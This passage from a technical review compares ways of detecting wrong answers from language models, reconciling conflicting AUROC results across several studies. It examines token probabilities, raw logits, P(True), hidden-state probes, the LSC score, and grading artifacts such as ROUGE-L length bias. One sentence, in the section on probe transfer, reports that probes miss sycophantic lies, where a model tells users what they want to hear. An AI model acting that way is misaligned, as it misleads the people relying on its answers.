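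On TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned models' results are the most vulnerable to bias because their scores depend most on answer extraction. Using the same extraction method for every response would remove this risk.

### Results on factual questions

The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA, first over the whole response and then over the exact answer tokens.

| Model | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
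| Mistral-7B | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.56 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, taking the minimum over only the exact tokens instead of the whole response turns a weak signal into a fairly good one. The gain of 0.15 is far larger than the margins of error Orgad and colleagues report, which are all below 0.01 in the table. For base Mistral-7B, the minimum over the whole response was already good, and the gain is only 0.03. The maximum stays close to chance for all four models, as expected if nearly every name contains at least one token that is almost fully determined by the others.

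The other two closed-book datasets are Movies and HotpotQA without documents. With TriviaQA included, there are twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the exact-token minimum scores between 0.73 and 0.85 in all of them. It scores higher than the exact-token mean in nine, the same in two and 0.01 lower in one. The exact-token maximum ranges from 0.46 to 0.61.

Using only the answer tokens doesn't improve every score. On HotpotQA, it raised the minimum from 0.73 to 0.78 for Mistral-7B and from 0.62 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B, but lowered the mean from 0.65 to 0.62 for Mistral-7B and from 0.67 to 0.62 for Llama-3-8B. The mean may do worse because a long name has a high mean probability even if the model was unsure how to begin it.

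A further experiment helps explain why even the minimum misses many errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each question at temperature 1, so that the frequency of an answer estimates the probability the model gives it. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names, and the most frequent came up only four times. Each name must have had a low probability. When they asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The tokens of "Caerleon" must have had high probabilities in most of those responses, so no way of combining those probabilities would flag the error.

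### Why long responses gain most

A long response contains many tokens that don't affect whether the answer is correct, and any of them can lower the response's minimum token probability. Suppose that each token outside the answer independently has a 10% chance of a probability below 0.3, because the model could have phrased its sentence differently. With three such tokens, the chance that at least one falls below 0.3 is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. With twenty, it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The minimum over the whole response is then low for most long responses, whether or not the answer is correct.

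Averaging probability over the whole response dilutes the signal from the answer tokens. If a wrong answer's two tokens average 0.4 less than a correct answer's, the mean over a five-token response differs by 0.16, but the mean over a 25-token response differs by only 0.03. Ordinary variation in the other 23 tokens can easily hide that difference.

*IUQ* (2026), which proposes a way to measure uncertainty in long texts, also reports that token-probability methods become less effective as responses get longer. It therefore has the model give short answers about each claim and scores those answers instead of the original text.

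Instruction-tuned models tend to answer in full sentences, which probably explains why they gain more than base models on TriviaQA when the score is restricted to answer tokens. Base models can be much briefer. For Llama-3-8B on Movies, the minimum is 0.74 with or without the restriction, and the mean and maximum change by only 0.01, which suggests that many responses contained little besides the name. However, the same base model gained 0.14 on HotpotQA, so the gain depends on the extra text rather than the type of model.

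Extra text doesn't account for the whole gap between the two versions of Mistral. Even with only the exact answer tokens, the minimum probability reaches 0.85 for the base model and 0.74 for the instruction-tuned one.

### Tasks where the scores fail

The exact-token scores of all four models lie between 0.50 and 0.62 on Winobias and between 0.46 and 0.52 on Winogrande. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on Winogrande, scoring only the exact answer tokens lowered the minimum from 0.59 to 0.46.

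These tasks don't test whether a model has stored a fact. In a typical Winobias item, "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the model has to work out who "she" is. Both candidates are in the question, so nothing makes the model spread its probability over many names. If it relies on the stereotype that developers are men, it can give "designer" as high a probability as it would give a correct answer. The argument that missing knowledge lowers probability doesn't apply to such errors.

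Results for questions with a supporting text fall in between. The exact-token minimum reaches 0.66 to 0.68 on HotpotQA with documents and 0.66 to 0.69 on Natural Questions, which is lower than the closed-book results. A model that copies the wrong name from a document can assign high probability to every token of that name.

On HotpotQA with documents, the exact-token maximum scores below 0.5 for all four models (0.44 to 0.47), so wrong answers tend to have slightly higher maxima than correct ones. Length could cause this, since every additional token is another chance for a value close to 1. The models' wrong answers may have been longer, or the extractor may have copied more words from wrong responses than the string search matched in correct ones, which would make the low score an artifact of unequal extraction. On TriviaQA, the maximum scores slightly above 0.5 and shows no sign of this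 effect.

The strangest value in the appendix is an AUROC of 0.02 for the mean exact-token probability of Mistral-7B on NLI. Almost every wrong answer had a higher mean than almost every correct one, so reversing the score would give a nearly perfect detector. Yet the minimum and maximum probabilities over the same tokens had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.48. A misprint is unlikely, because the mean logit on these answers also had an extreme AUROC of 0.93, while the minimum and maximum logits were again close to 0.5.

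A systematic difference in length between correct and wrong answers could produce this pattern. Suppose every answer starts with a token at 0.4 and continues with tokens at 1. A two-token answer has a mean of 0.70 and a four-token answer has a mean of 0.85, but both have a minimum of 0.4 and a maximum of 1. If wrong answers nearly always had more tokens than correct ones, the mean would rank wrong answers higher, while the minimum and maximum would not separate the two groups. The other three models score between 0.46 and 0.57 on the same measure, so the task alone does not explain the effect. Using the effect as a detector would be unwise without knowing its cause.

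### Asking the model whether it was right

Orgad and colleagues compared the token scores with two other methods that use only the model itself, *P(True)* and a probe. In *P(True)*, the model is given the question and its own proposed answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability it assigns to "True". The table compares both methods with the minimum, using the exact-answer version of each method.

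| Dataset | Model | Minimum | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
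| Winobias | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

P(True) never beats the minimum on TriviaQA, although it requires an extra run of the model. It does better with the instruction-tuned models, perhaps because they were trained more on answering direct questions about a text.

Later results for P(True) vary widely. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77 on medical questions, the best of any method that used only the model's output. On the same questions, token entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, was close to or below chance. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on questions about tables. With Gemini, P(True) scored 0.51, while asking the model to state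 its confidence scored 0.81.

### What a probe adds, and what it costs

The probe is a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its input is the hidden state at one token, which is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes there. Orgad and colleagues trained probes at different layers and tokens and used validation data to choose the layer. The probes in the table use the hidden state at the last exact answer token.

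On TriviaQA, the trained probe outperforms the minimum for Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 0.85 against 0.74. For the two base models, the minimum does about as well as the probe and needs no training. On Winobias, the probe detects most errors while the token scores are close to guessing, so the hidden states contain information about these errors that the token probabilities don't reflect.

A probe partly detects how hard the question is. A probe that read only the end of the question, before the model had written anything, still reached 0.73 to 0.77 on TriviaQA. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored 0.76, slightly above the exact-token minimum.

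Orgad and colleagues also tested whether probes could distinguish between different answers to the same question, using them to select one of the 30 sampled responses. On TriviaQA, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63% with greedy decoding to 71%, compared with 67% for taking the most frequent answer. On questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the correct one at least once, accuracy rose from 11% to 53%. For base Mistral-7B, selecting with the probe was no better overall than greedy decoding (62% against 63%). This fits the AUROC results, in which the probe helped the instruction-tuned Mistral but not the base model.

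The probe needs labeled answers and access to the model's hidden states. Orgad and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 graded answers per dataset. The hidden states are available only to someone who has the model's weights, so a user of a commercial model may get token probabilities but will not normally get them.

Probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs they reported were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for truth, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse direction between datasets. The transferred probes also rarely beat the exact-token minimum of the logits, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies.

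Later work has improved on these results but has not removed the problem. In *TriLens* (2026), an older type of probe fell from an average AUROC of 0.78 on the benchmark it was trained on to 0.68 on others, while a new probe that uses the entropy of predictions at each layer fell only from 0.91 to 0.85. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on one collection of responses scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another collection, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries.

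The mix of training data matters too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. The probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each, which suggests that a general signal exists but that training on a single dataset doesn't reliably find it.

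## A 2026 study in which the same softmax scores do much worse

For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 for the minimum token probability over the exact answer tokens. Luo and colleagues got 0.58 with the same model, dataset and formula. An AUROC of 0.82 would make the minimum probability a good detector that needs no training, while 0.58 is only a little better than guessing.

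Luo and colleagues mainly studied how probes detect wrong answers and used token scores only as baselines. They found that some of a probe's predictions depend on information flowing from the question to the answer, while others depend on the answer alone, and they built two new detectors around this difference. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, the detectors reached 0.81 and 0.83 after training on 2,000 examples. Those scores are far above 0.58 but about equal to the 0.82 that Orgad and colleagues got without training, so how much a trained detector seems to gain depends on which of these two results it is compared with.

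### Softmax and logit scores in the 2026 study

Luo and colleagues report token scores for four Llama base models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and for the base models of Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3. They tested each model on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Three of these, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, also appear in the 2024 study. The fourth, PopQA, contains questions about named people, places and works, many of them obscure. The detectors' input was the question followed by the model's answer, with no mention of documents, so all four tests appear to be closed-book.

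GPT-4o extracted the exact answer from each response. Luo and colleagues took the raw logit and softmax probability of every token in that answer, then computed the mean, maximum and minimum of the logits and of the probabilities. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B, along with that of their standard probe.

| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax mean | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
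| Softmax maximum | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Softmax minimum | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Logit mean | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Logit maximum | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Logit minimum | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The softmax scores perform poorly on every dataset, with little difference between them. The logit minimum performs much better on PopQA and TriviaQA. On PopQA it comes close to the probe, and for Mistral-7B-v0.3 both score 0.87. For Llama-3-8B, the logit minimum is barely better than the softmax scores on HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

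The other models show much the same pattern. The softmax minimum scores between 0.49 and 0.65 in all 24 combinations of six models and four datasets. On TriviaQA, it scores between 0.56 and 0.58 for all six models, although the largest has about seventy times as many parameters as the smallest. The logit minimum varies more on that dataset, from 0.62 to 0.77. It beats the softmax minimum in 20 of the 24 combinations.

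The two studies also differ on which way of combining token probabilities worked best. In Orgad and colleagues' closed-book tests, the exact-token minimum beat the mean in nine of twelve cases. In the 2026 results, the softmax mean beat the softmax minimum in 19 of 24 cases, but with the raw logits of the same answers, the minimum was the best of the three scores in 22 of 24. A single low-scoring token was therefore a useful sign of error in the logits, but mostly lost that advantage in the probabilities.

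### The two studies side by side

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B appear in both studies. Orgad and colleagues' code instructions list version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, so the table uses the 2026 results for that version. Version 0.1 gives nearly the same values on TriviaQA, with 0.57 for the softmax minimum and 0.77 for the logit minimum. All scores cover only the exact answer tokens, and the 2024 HotpotQA results come from the setting without documents.

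| Dataset and model | Score | Orgad and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | Softmax mean | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| | Softmax maximum | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| | Softmax minimum | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | Softmax mean | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| | Softmax maximum | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | Softmax minimum | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| | Logit minimum | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | Softmax mean | 0.62 | 0.62 |
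| | Softmax minimum | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | Softmax mean | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| | Softmax minimum | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The softmax minimum differs most between the studies, scoring 0.16 to 0.27 lower in 2026. The softmax means match on HotpotQA and differ by 0.10 and 0.18 on TriviaQA. The softmax maximum is no worse in 2026 than in 2024. The logit scores differ by at most 0.08 on these datasets. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the softmax minimum therefore does better than the logit minimum in 2024 but much worse in 2026.

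Chance can't explain gaps of this size. With 2,000 questions split evenly between right and wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.013.

*Lowest Span Confidence*, a separate paper, reports an AUROC of 0.888 for the minimum token probability with Mistral-7B-v0.3 on TriviaQA, which is closer to the 2024 figures. That minimum covers the whole response, so it isn't the same measurement, but extra tokens usually make the minimum a worse detector.

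### What a logit keeps and the softmax removes

The softmax minimum and the logit minimum come from the same forward pass of the model, so it may seem odd that they can differ so much. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how they are related. For a chosen token with logit $z$ and probability $p$,

$$z = \ln p + \ln \sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k}$$

The second term measures the overall level of the logits at that position, which the softmax discards. A logit score therefore depends on both the token's probability and this level, while a softmax score depends only on the probability.

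Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model writes the first one at each of these positions:

| Position | Logits | Logit of chosen token | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 18, 17 | 20 | 0.84 | 20.17 |
| B | 12, 10, 9 | 12 | 0.84 | 12.17 |
| C | 20, 19.5, 19 | 20 | 0.51 | 20.68 |

The probability is the same at A and B, but the logits differ by 8. The model is much less certain at C than at B, yet the chosen token has a higher logit at C. A detector that uses logits would rate B the most suspect of the three, and one that uses probabilities would rate C the most suspect. When an answer has several tokens, the lowest logit and the lowest probability may also belong to different tokens.

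The level of the logits could carry information about knowledge by reflecting how familiar the subject is. A model computes each logit by comparing its last hidden state with a stored vector for that token. If a well-known subject brings the hidden state closer to the vectors of many related names, all their logits rise together, and the probability of any one of them may not change much. PopQA mixes famous and obscure subjects, so a familiarity signal should be especially useful there, and the logit minimum does best on that dataset.

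There are also reasons to doubt this. The training penalty for a token is $-\ln p$, which doesn't change when all the logits move together, so training never directly rewards a model for having a high or low level. The level may depend on the kind of word that comes next, the position in the sentence, or the spelling of a name. Even then, it could produce a high AUROC on a mixed dataset. If questions about capitals had higher levels than questions about composers, and the model answered more of them correctly, the level would separate right answers from wrong ones without reflecting what the model had learned about any particular city. Comparing the level between right and wrong answers to the same kind of question would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports such a comparison.

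The level can explain why a logit score sometimes beats a softmax score within one study. But the softmax minimum doesn't include the level, so the level can't explain that score's drop from 0.85 to 0.58.

### Prompts, labels and decoding

Luo and colleagues don't state their answer prompt, decoding settings or rule for marking an answer correct, so the studies may differ in ways that affect the scores.

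Most differences of this kind should change the logit scores too. If many labels were wrong, for example, every detector would look worse. But the two studies' probes perform similarly on TriviaQA, with 0.82 in 2024 and 0.78 in 2026 for Llama-3-8B, and 0.84 and 0.82 for Mistral-7B. The logit minimum for Mistral-7B also fell by only 0.03. Grading errors would have to be related to the probabilities in some special way to make the softmax minimum perform much worse while barely affecting these other detectors.

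A different prompt is harder to rule out. Examples in the prompt can make a model more certain about the form of its answer, which could push most probabilities close to 1. The remaining differences between right and wrong answers might then be mostly noise, while the logits could still vary with the level. This would explain why only the softmax scores did worse, but we can't check it without the prompt.

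Sampling instead of greedy decoding would not by itself explain the result. Sampling sometimes picks low-probability tokens, which are often wrong, and this should help a detector that uses low probability as a sign of error.

P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, also did worse in the 2026 study. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.50 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and from 0.56 to 0.48 for Mistral-7B. Since the probability of "True" is another softmax output, an error in computing probabilities might have affected both methods. However, P(True) is sensitive to how the question and the proposed answer are presented, so its drop is weak evidence of such an error.

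### Answer extraction

The 2024 study's AUROC for the exact-token minimum may be too high because the study located right and wrong answers by different methods. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to locate both, with up to five attempts each, and kept only successful extractions. A manual check found that 96.6% of the extracted exact answer tokens were correct. Their procedure is better in this respect, so 0.58 might be the true value and 0.85 the result of biased extraction.

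Biased extraction is unlikely to explain the gap, because the whole-response results from 2024 involve no choice of tokens. On TriviaQA, the minimum softmax probability over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral-7B and 0.79 for Llama-3-8B, both more than 0.2 above the 2026 results. Apart from any effect of discarding responses with no extractable answer, biased extraction could explain at most the small further gains from scoring only the exact answer tokens.

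Extracting a repetition of the answer instead of its first occurrence could also have lowered the 2026 scores. Base models often continue after answering and may repeat the answer. Luo and colleagues require the extracted answer to be a substring of the response, but they don't say which occurrence they score if there are several. A repeated name usually has a probability close to 1 whether it is right or wrong, because the model can copy it from the earlier text. Scoring the repetition would therefore make the softmax minimum a weaker signal. It is unclear whether the same mistake would weaken the logit minimum, and nothing in the paper shows that the mistake occurred.

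Very short answers also can't explain why the three softmax scores are so similar in the 2026 study. If most answers had only one token, the mean, maximum and minimum would be nearly equal for softmax probabilities, but also for logits. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the logit scores are 0.60, 0.52 and 0.71.

### Processed scores in generation libraries

Many researchers run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers software library. Its text-generation function can return two sets of numbers, "logits" and "scores". According to Hugging Face's *用于生成的工具*, the Chinese edition of its page on generation tools, both contain a pre-softmax value for every vocabulary token. The "logits" are unprocessed, while the "scores" include any adjustments that the user's generation settings require.

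These adjustments can include temperature, top-k filtering and top-p filtering, according to *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum. Top-k filtering keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, often 0.9. Applying the softmax after filtering spreads all the probability over the remaining tokens, so the result is no longer the model's original distribution. The library's developers added the unprocessed logits as an option in a change titled *ENH*. One reason they gave was that users may want the probability of a particular answer.

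Luo and colleagues call their two families of baselines "Logits" and "Scores", the same names as the two library outputs. They may have taken the softmax of the processed values. If so, the results would differ from those given by their written definition, which applies the softmax to the same raw logits they use for the logit scores.

Some common settings would distort the scores too little to explain the gap. With top-p filtering at 0.9, the remaining tokens hold at least 90% of the probability, so dividing by their total raises any probability by at most a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A token at 0.30 would rise to 0.33 at most and would still look suspect. Tokens at 0.92 and 0.99 would both become 1, but this removes information only among tokens that were already likely.

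Stronger filtering could change the scores more. If a token has a probability of 0.30 and the next most probable token has 0.25, keeping only those two raises the first to 0.55. Keeping only one token gives every chosen token a probability of 1, which makes the score useless. A very low temperature also pushes the most probable token toward 1, but it tends to preserve the order of the probabilities, and AUROC depends only on that order. Strong filtering would degrade the minimum most, since it changes low probabilities more than high ones, and this roughly matches the comparison between the studies. But under ordinary greedy decoding the library applies none of these three adjustments, and the two outputs are the same unless the user has turned on another one, such as a repetition penalty.

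The "Logits" rows in the 2024 paper may not contain raw logits, so the studies' closely matching logit scores may come from two slightly different quantities. Mislabeled rows would not resolve the conflict, however, because the 2024 paper's two exact-token minima for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA are 0.85 and 0.80, both far above 0.58.

The cause of the difference remains unexplained. The published evidence favors the higher values for TriviaQA, because the whole-response results from 2024 and the separate result from *Lowest Span Confidence* both support them. The difference most likely comes from something that affects the probabilities but not the logits, such as the prompt, the scored position or the processing of the scores. Both studies have public code, so computing the softmax minimum with both programs on the same saved answers and raw logits would show whether the calculation is responsible.

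### OpenHalDet and the effect of a shared protocol

Differences in set-up are a common problem in this field. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the models and datasets used in earlier work on detectors and finds so much variation that a gap between two published results may have little to do with the detectors. Its benchmark tests 16 detectors on the same responses from 17 datasets, with the same GPT-4o-mini labels. It uses the model's own chat format for every prompt and excludes refusals.

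The closest method to the scores discussed here is perplexity, which ranks answers in the same way as the length-normalised probability. Li and colleagues report its average AUROC over their question-answering datasets:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 |

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only four methods did better than perplexity, and all four train a classifier on hidden states. Perplexity also beat the methods that compare five extra responses to each question. Softmax probabilities can therefore be useful under a controlled protocol, which makes it less likely that scores near 0.6 are a general limit. But perplexity's scores varied a great deal between tasks and models, from 0.51 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on science problems to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on choosing the right software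 tool.

OpenHalDet doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two studies of exact answer tokens. It includes neither the minimum nor any score based on raw logits, and its perplexity score covers the whole response rather than just the exact answer tokens. All its models are instruction-tuned, while the two studies disagree about base models. Its question-answering average also combines trivia with multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied text.

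The benchmark would be a good place to run the missing test. It already stores each response with its token log-probabilities, so the softmax minimum could be computed without generating new responses. Comparing it with the logit minimum would also require saving the raw logits, and both scores would need the positions of the exact answer tokens.

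## Averaging over pairs of words instead of all tokens or one

Averaging over a whole response can hide a short error, while taking the minimum can flag a correct answer because it contains one rare name or a word split oddly into tokens. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues propose a score, LSC, that averages over each pair of neighboring words and keeps the lowest average in the response.

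### How the score works

LSC first rebuilds words from tokens. A word is any unbroken run of characters between spaces, so a comma or full stop belongs to the word it touches. If $G_k$ is the set of tokens in word $k$, the word's average and the final score are

$$q_k = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} p_i, \qquad \text{LSC} = -\ln \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}$$

A one-word response gets $-\ln q_1$. A high LSC, which means a low pair average, is the warning sign.

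Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and answers "The bridge opened in May 1931." The right answer is March 1932. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word | Token probabilities | Word average | Average with next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| bridge | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| opened | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| in | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| May | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
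| 1931. | 0.95, 0.25, 0.90 | 0.70 | |

The lowest pair is "May 1931.", with an average of 0.50 and an LSC of 0.69. The minimum token probability is 0.25, and the mean over all eight tokens is 0.77.

The model answers another question correctly with "The Øresund bridge opened in July 2000." It gave "Ø" a probability of only 0.20 because it could have written "Oresund" or left the name out. The other tokens all have high probabilities, and the mean over all tokens is 0.89. Ranking by the minimum token probability puts this correct answer below the wrong one. But "Øresund" averages 0.72 as a word, and the lowest pair of words averages 0.84, so LSC ranks the two answers correctly.

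The mean also ranks them correctly, but only because the wrong answer is short. With twelve more tokens at 0.98 each, the wrong answer's mean would rise to 0.90, above the correct answer's mean, while the wrong answer's lowest pair would still average 0.50.

LSC works well here because the two uncertain words are adjacent. If the model had given the month, "May", a probability of 0.95, the lowest pair would have averaged 0.825, almost the same as in the correct answer. Averaging within words contributes to this because the near-certain tokens "19" and "." raise the average of the year. The same happens with long names.

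### Where it beats the minimum

Qiao and colleagues scored whole responses from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions per dataset and greedy decoding. The models answered Natural Questions and TriviaQA closed-book. For SQuAD and CoQA, they saw a passage containing the answer, and for CoQA they also saw an earlier conversation about the passage. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

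| Model | Dataset | Perplexity | Minimum | LSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.826 |
| | SQuAD | 0.388 | 0.752 | 0.840 |
| | CoQA | 0.323 | 0.731 | 0.835 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 0.755 | 0.797 | 0.773 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.822 |
| | SQuAD | 0.336 | 0.545 | 0.673 |
| | CoQA | 0.304 | 0.570 | 0.730 |

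With Llama-2-7B, the three scores nearly tie on TriviaQA but differ widely on SQuAD. The plain minimum beats LSC on Natural Questions for both models and on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over all four models, LSC beats the minimum by 0.02 on Natural Questions and 0.01 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.07 on SQuAD and 0.08 on CoQA. The choice between them therefore matters little on average for closed-book questions, although LSC gained 0.10 with Gemma-2-9B on Natural Questions.

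On these datasets, some averaging over tokens helps, but the gains don't come from pairing the words. Over all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the minimum token has an average AUROC of 0.752 and LSC 0.799, while the lowest single word reaches 0.807. Averaging the two lowest words anywhere in the response gives 0.820, so requiring them to be neighbors makes the score slightly worse. Groups of tokens with random sizes, which ignore word boundaries, reach 0.788, so it hardly matters whether the averages follow words.

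Neighboring words do matter in longer texts. RAGTruth is a collection of responses that people checked against supplied documents. On it, LSC scored 0.587, while the lowest single word scored 0.375 and the minimum token 0.428. A long text nearly always contains some unlikely word, and averaging that word with its neighbor reduces its effect.

### Why perplexity falls below chance

In the table, perplexity has scores between 0.30 and 0.39 on SQuAD and CoQA, so answers graded wrong tended to have lower perplexity than answers graded correct. A likely explanation is that answer length affects both perplexity and grading.

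Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied systems in which a small model answers easy questions and passes the rest to a larger one. When they used the product of the token probabilities to decide, the small model passed on too many long outputs. The geometric mean overcorrected for length, so the small model passed on too many short ones. They also found that token probabilities tend to rise as an output goes on.

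A longer answer can have a lower product of token probabilities but a higher geometric mean, even when the model is equally uncertain about how to begin. Suppose the first token of every answer has a probability of 0.5 and each later token has 0.95. A two-token answer then has a product of 0.48 and a geometric mean of 0.69, while a ten-token answer has a product of 0.32 and a geometric mean of 0.89.

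The second effect comes from automatic grading. One of the two rules that Qiao and colleagues used is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. If a response of $n$ words contains the whole reference of $r$ words, then

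$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n + r}$$

Qiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if this score was at least 0.5, which requires $n \le 3r$. If the reference is one word, the response can therefore be at most three words long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the twelve-word reply scores 0.15 and counts as wrong. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

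The table above uses the other rule, which requires a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.9 between the response and the reference. A separate model represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, and the similarity measures how close the two lists are. A full-sentence response can easily fall below 0.9 when the reference is a single name.

On SQuAD and CoQA, the model can copy much of a full-sentence answer from the passage or question, so most of the answer's tokens have high probabilities. Such an answer has low perplexity, but the grading tends to mark it wrong because it is long. This would push perplexity's AUROC below 0.5 and inflate the results of the minimum and LSC, which both tend to give longer responses more suspect scores. With Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, perplexity's AUROC stayed between 0.58 and 0.67 on these datasets, so the effect depends on the model, possibly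 because models differ in how briefly they answer.

### Grading the same answers twice

To measure the effect of grading, *The Illusion of Progress* graded each answer once by ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct without examples in the prompt.

| | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o-mini |
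|---|---|---|
| Answers graded correct, TriviaQA | 29% | 65% |
| Answers graded correct, Natural Questions | 8% | 39% |
| AUROC of perplexity, TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.627 |
| AUROC of perplexity, Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| AUROC of response length, TriviaQA | 0.929 | 0.673 |
| AUROC of response length, Natural Questions | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity goes from a strong detector to a weak one when the grader changes, although the answers and their probabilities stay the same. The paper reports the fall on Natural Questions as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value, but relative to the higher value of 0.852, the fall is 31%. The number of words in the response is a better detector than perplexity under both graders. Its score is still above 0.6 under GPT-4o-mini, so wrong answers were longer on average, but ROUGE-L greatly exaggerates the difference.

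For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, however, perplexity's score rose from 0.733 under ROUGE-L to 0.789 under GPT-4o-mini. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, it reached 0.826, well above the 0.640 for length. A softmax score can therefore work well with careful grading, but these results don't justify expecting the same from every model.

The paper's perplexity results are hard to interpret. Mistral's perplexity fell as its responses got longer, with a correlation of $-0.42$. Since ROUGE-L tends to mark long responses wrong, perplexity's AUROC against it should be below 0.5, as it was for two models on SQuAD and CoQA. But all of the paper's more than 200 AUROCs are at least 0.5. The researchers may have used each score in whichever direction separated the answers better. If so, the 0.852 could mean that low perplexity predicted answers graded wrong.

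When people checked 200 Mistral answers, their judgments agreed far better with GPT-4o-mini's (agreement score 0.72) than with ROUGE-L's (0.14), where 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers chose many answers on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the check exaggerates how often ROUGE-L is wrong overall.

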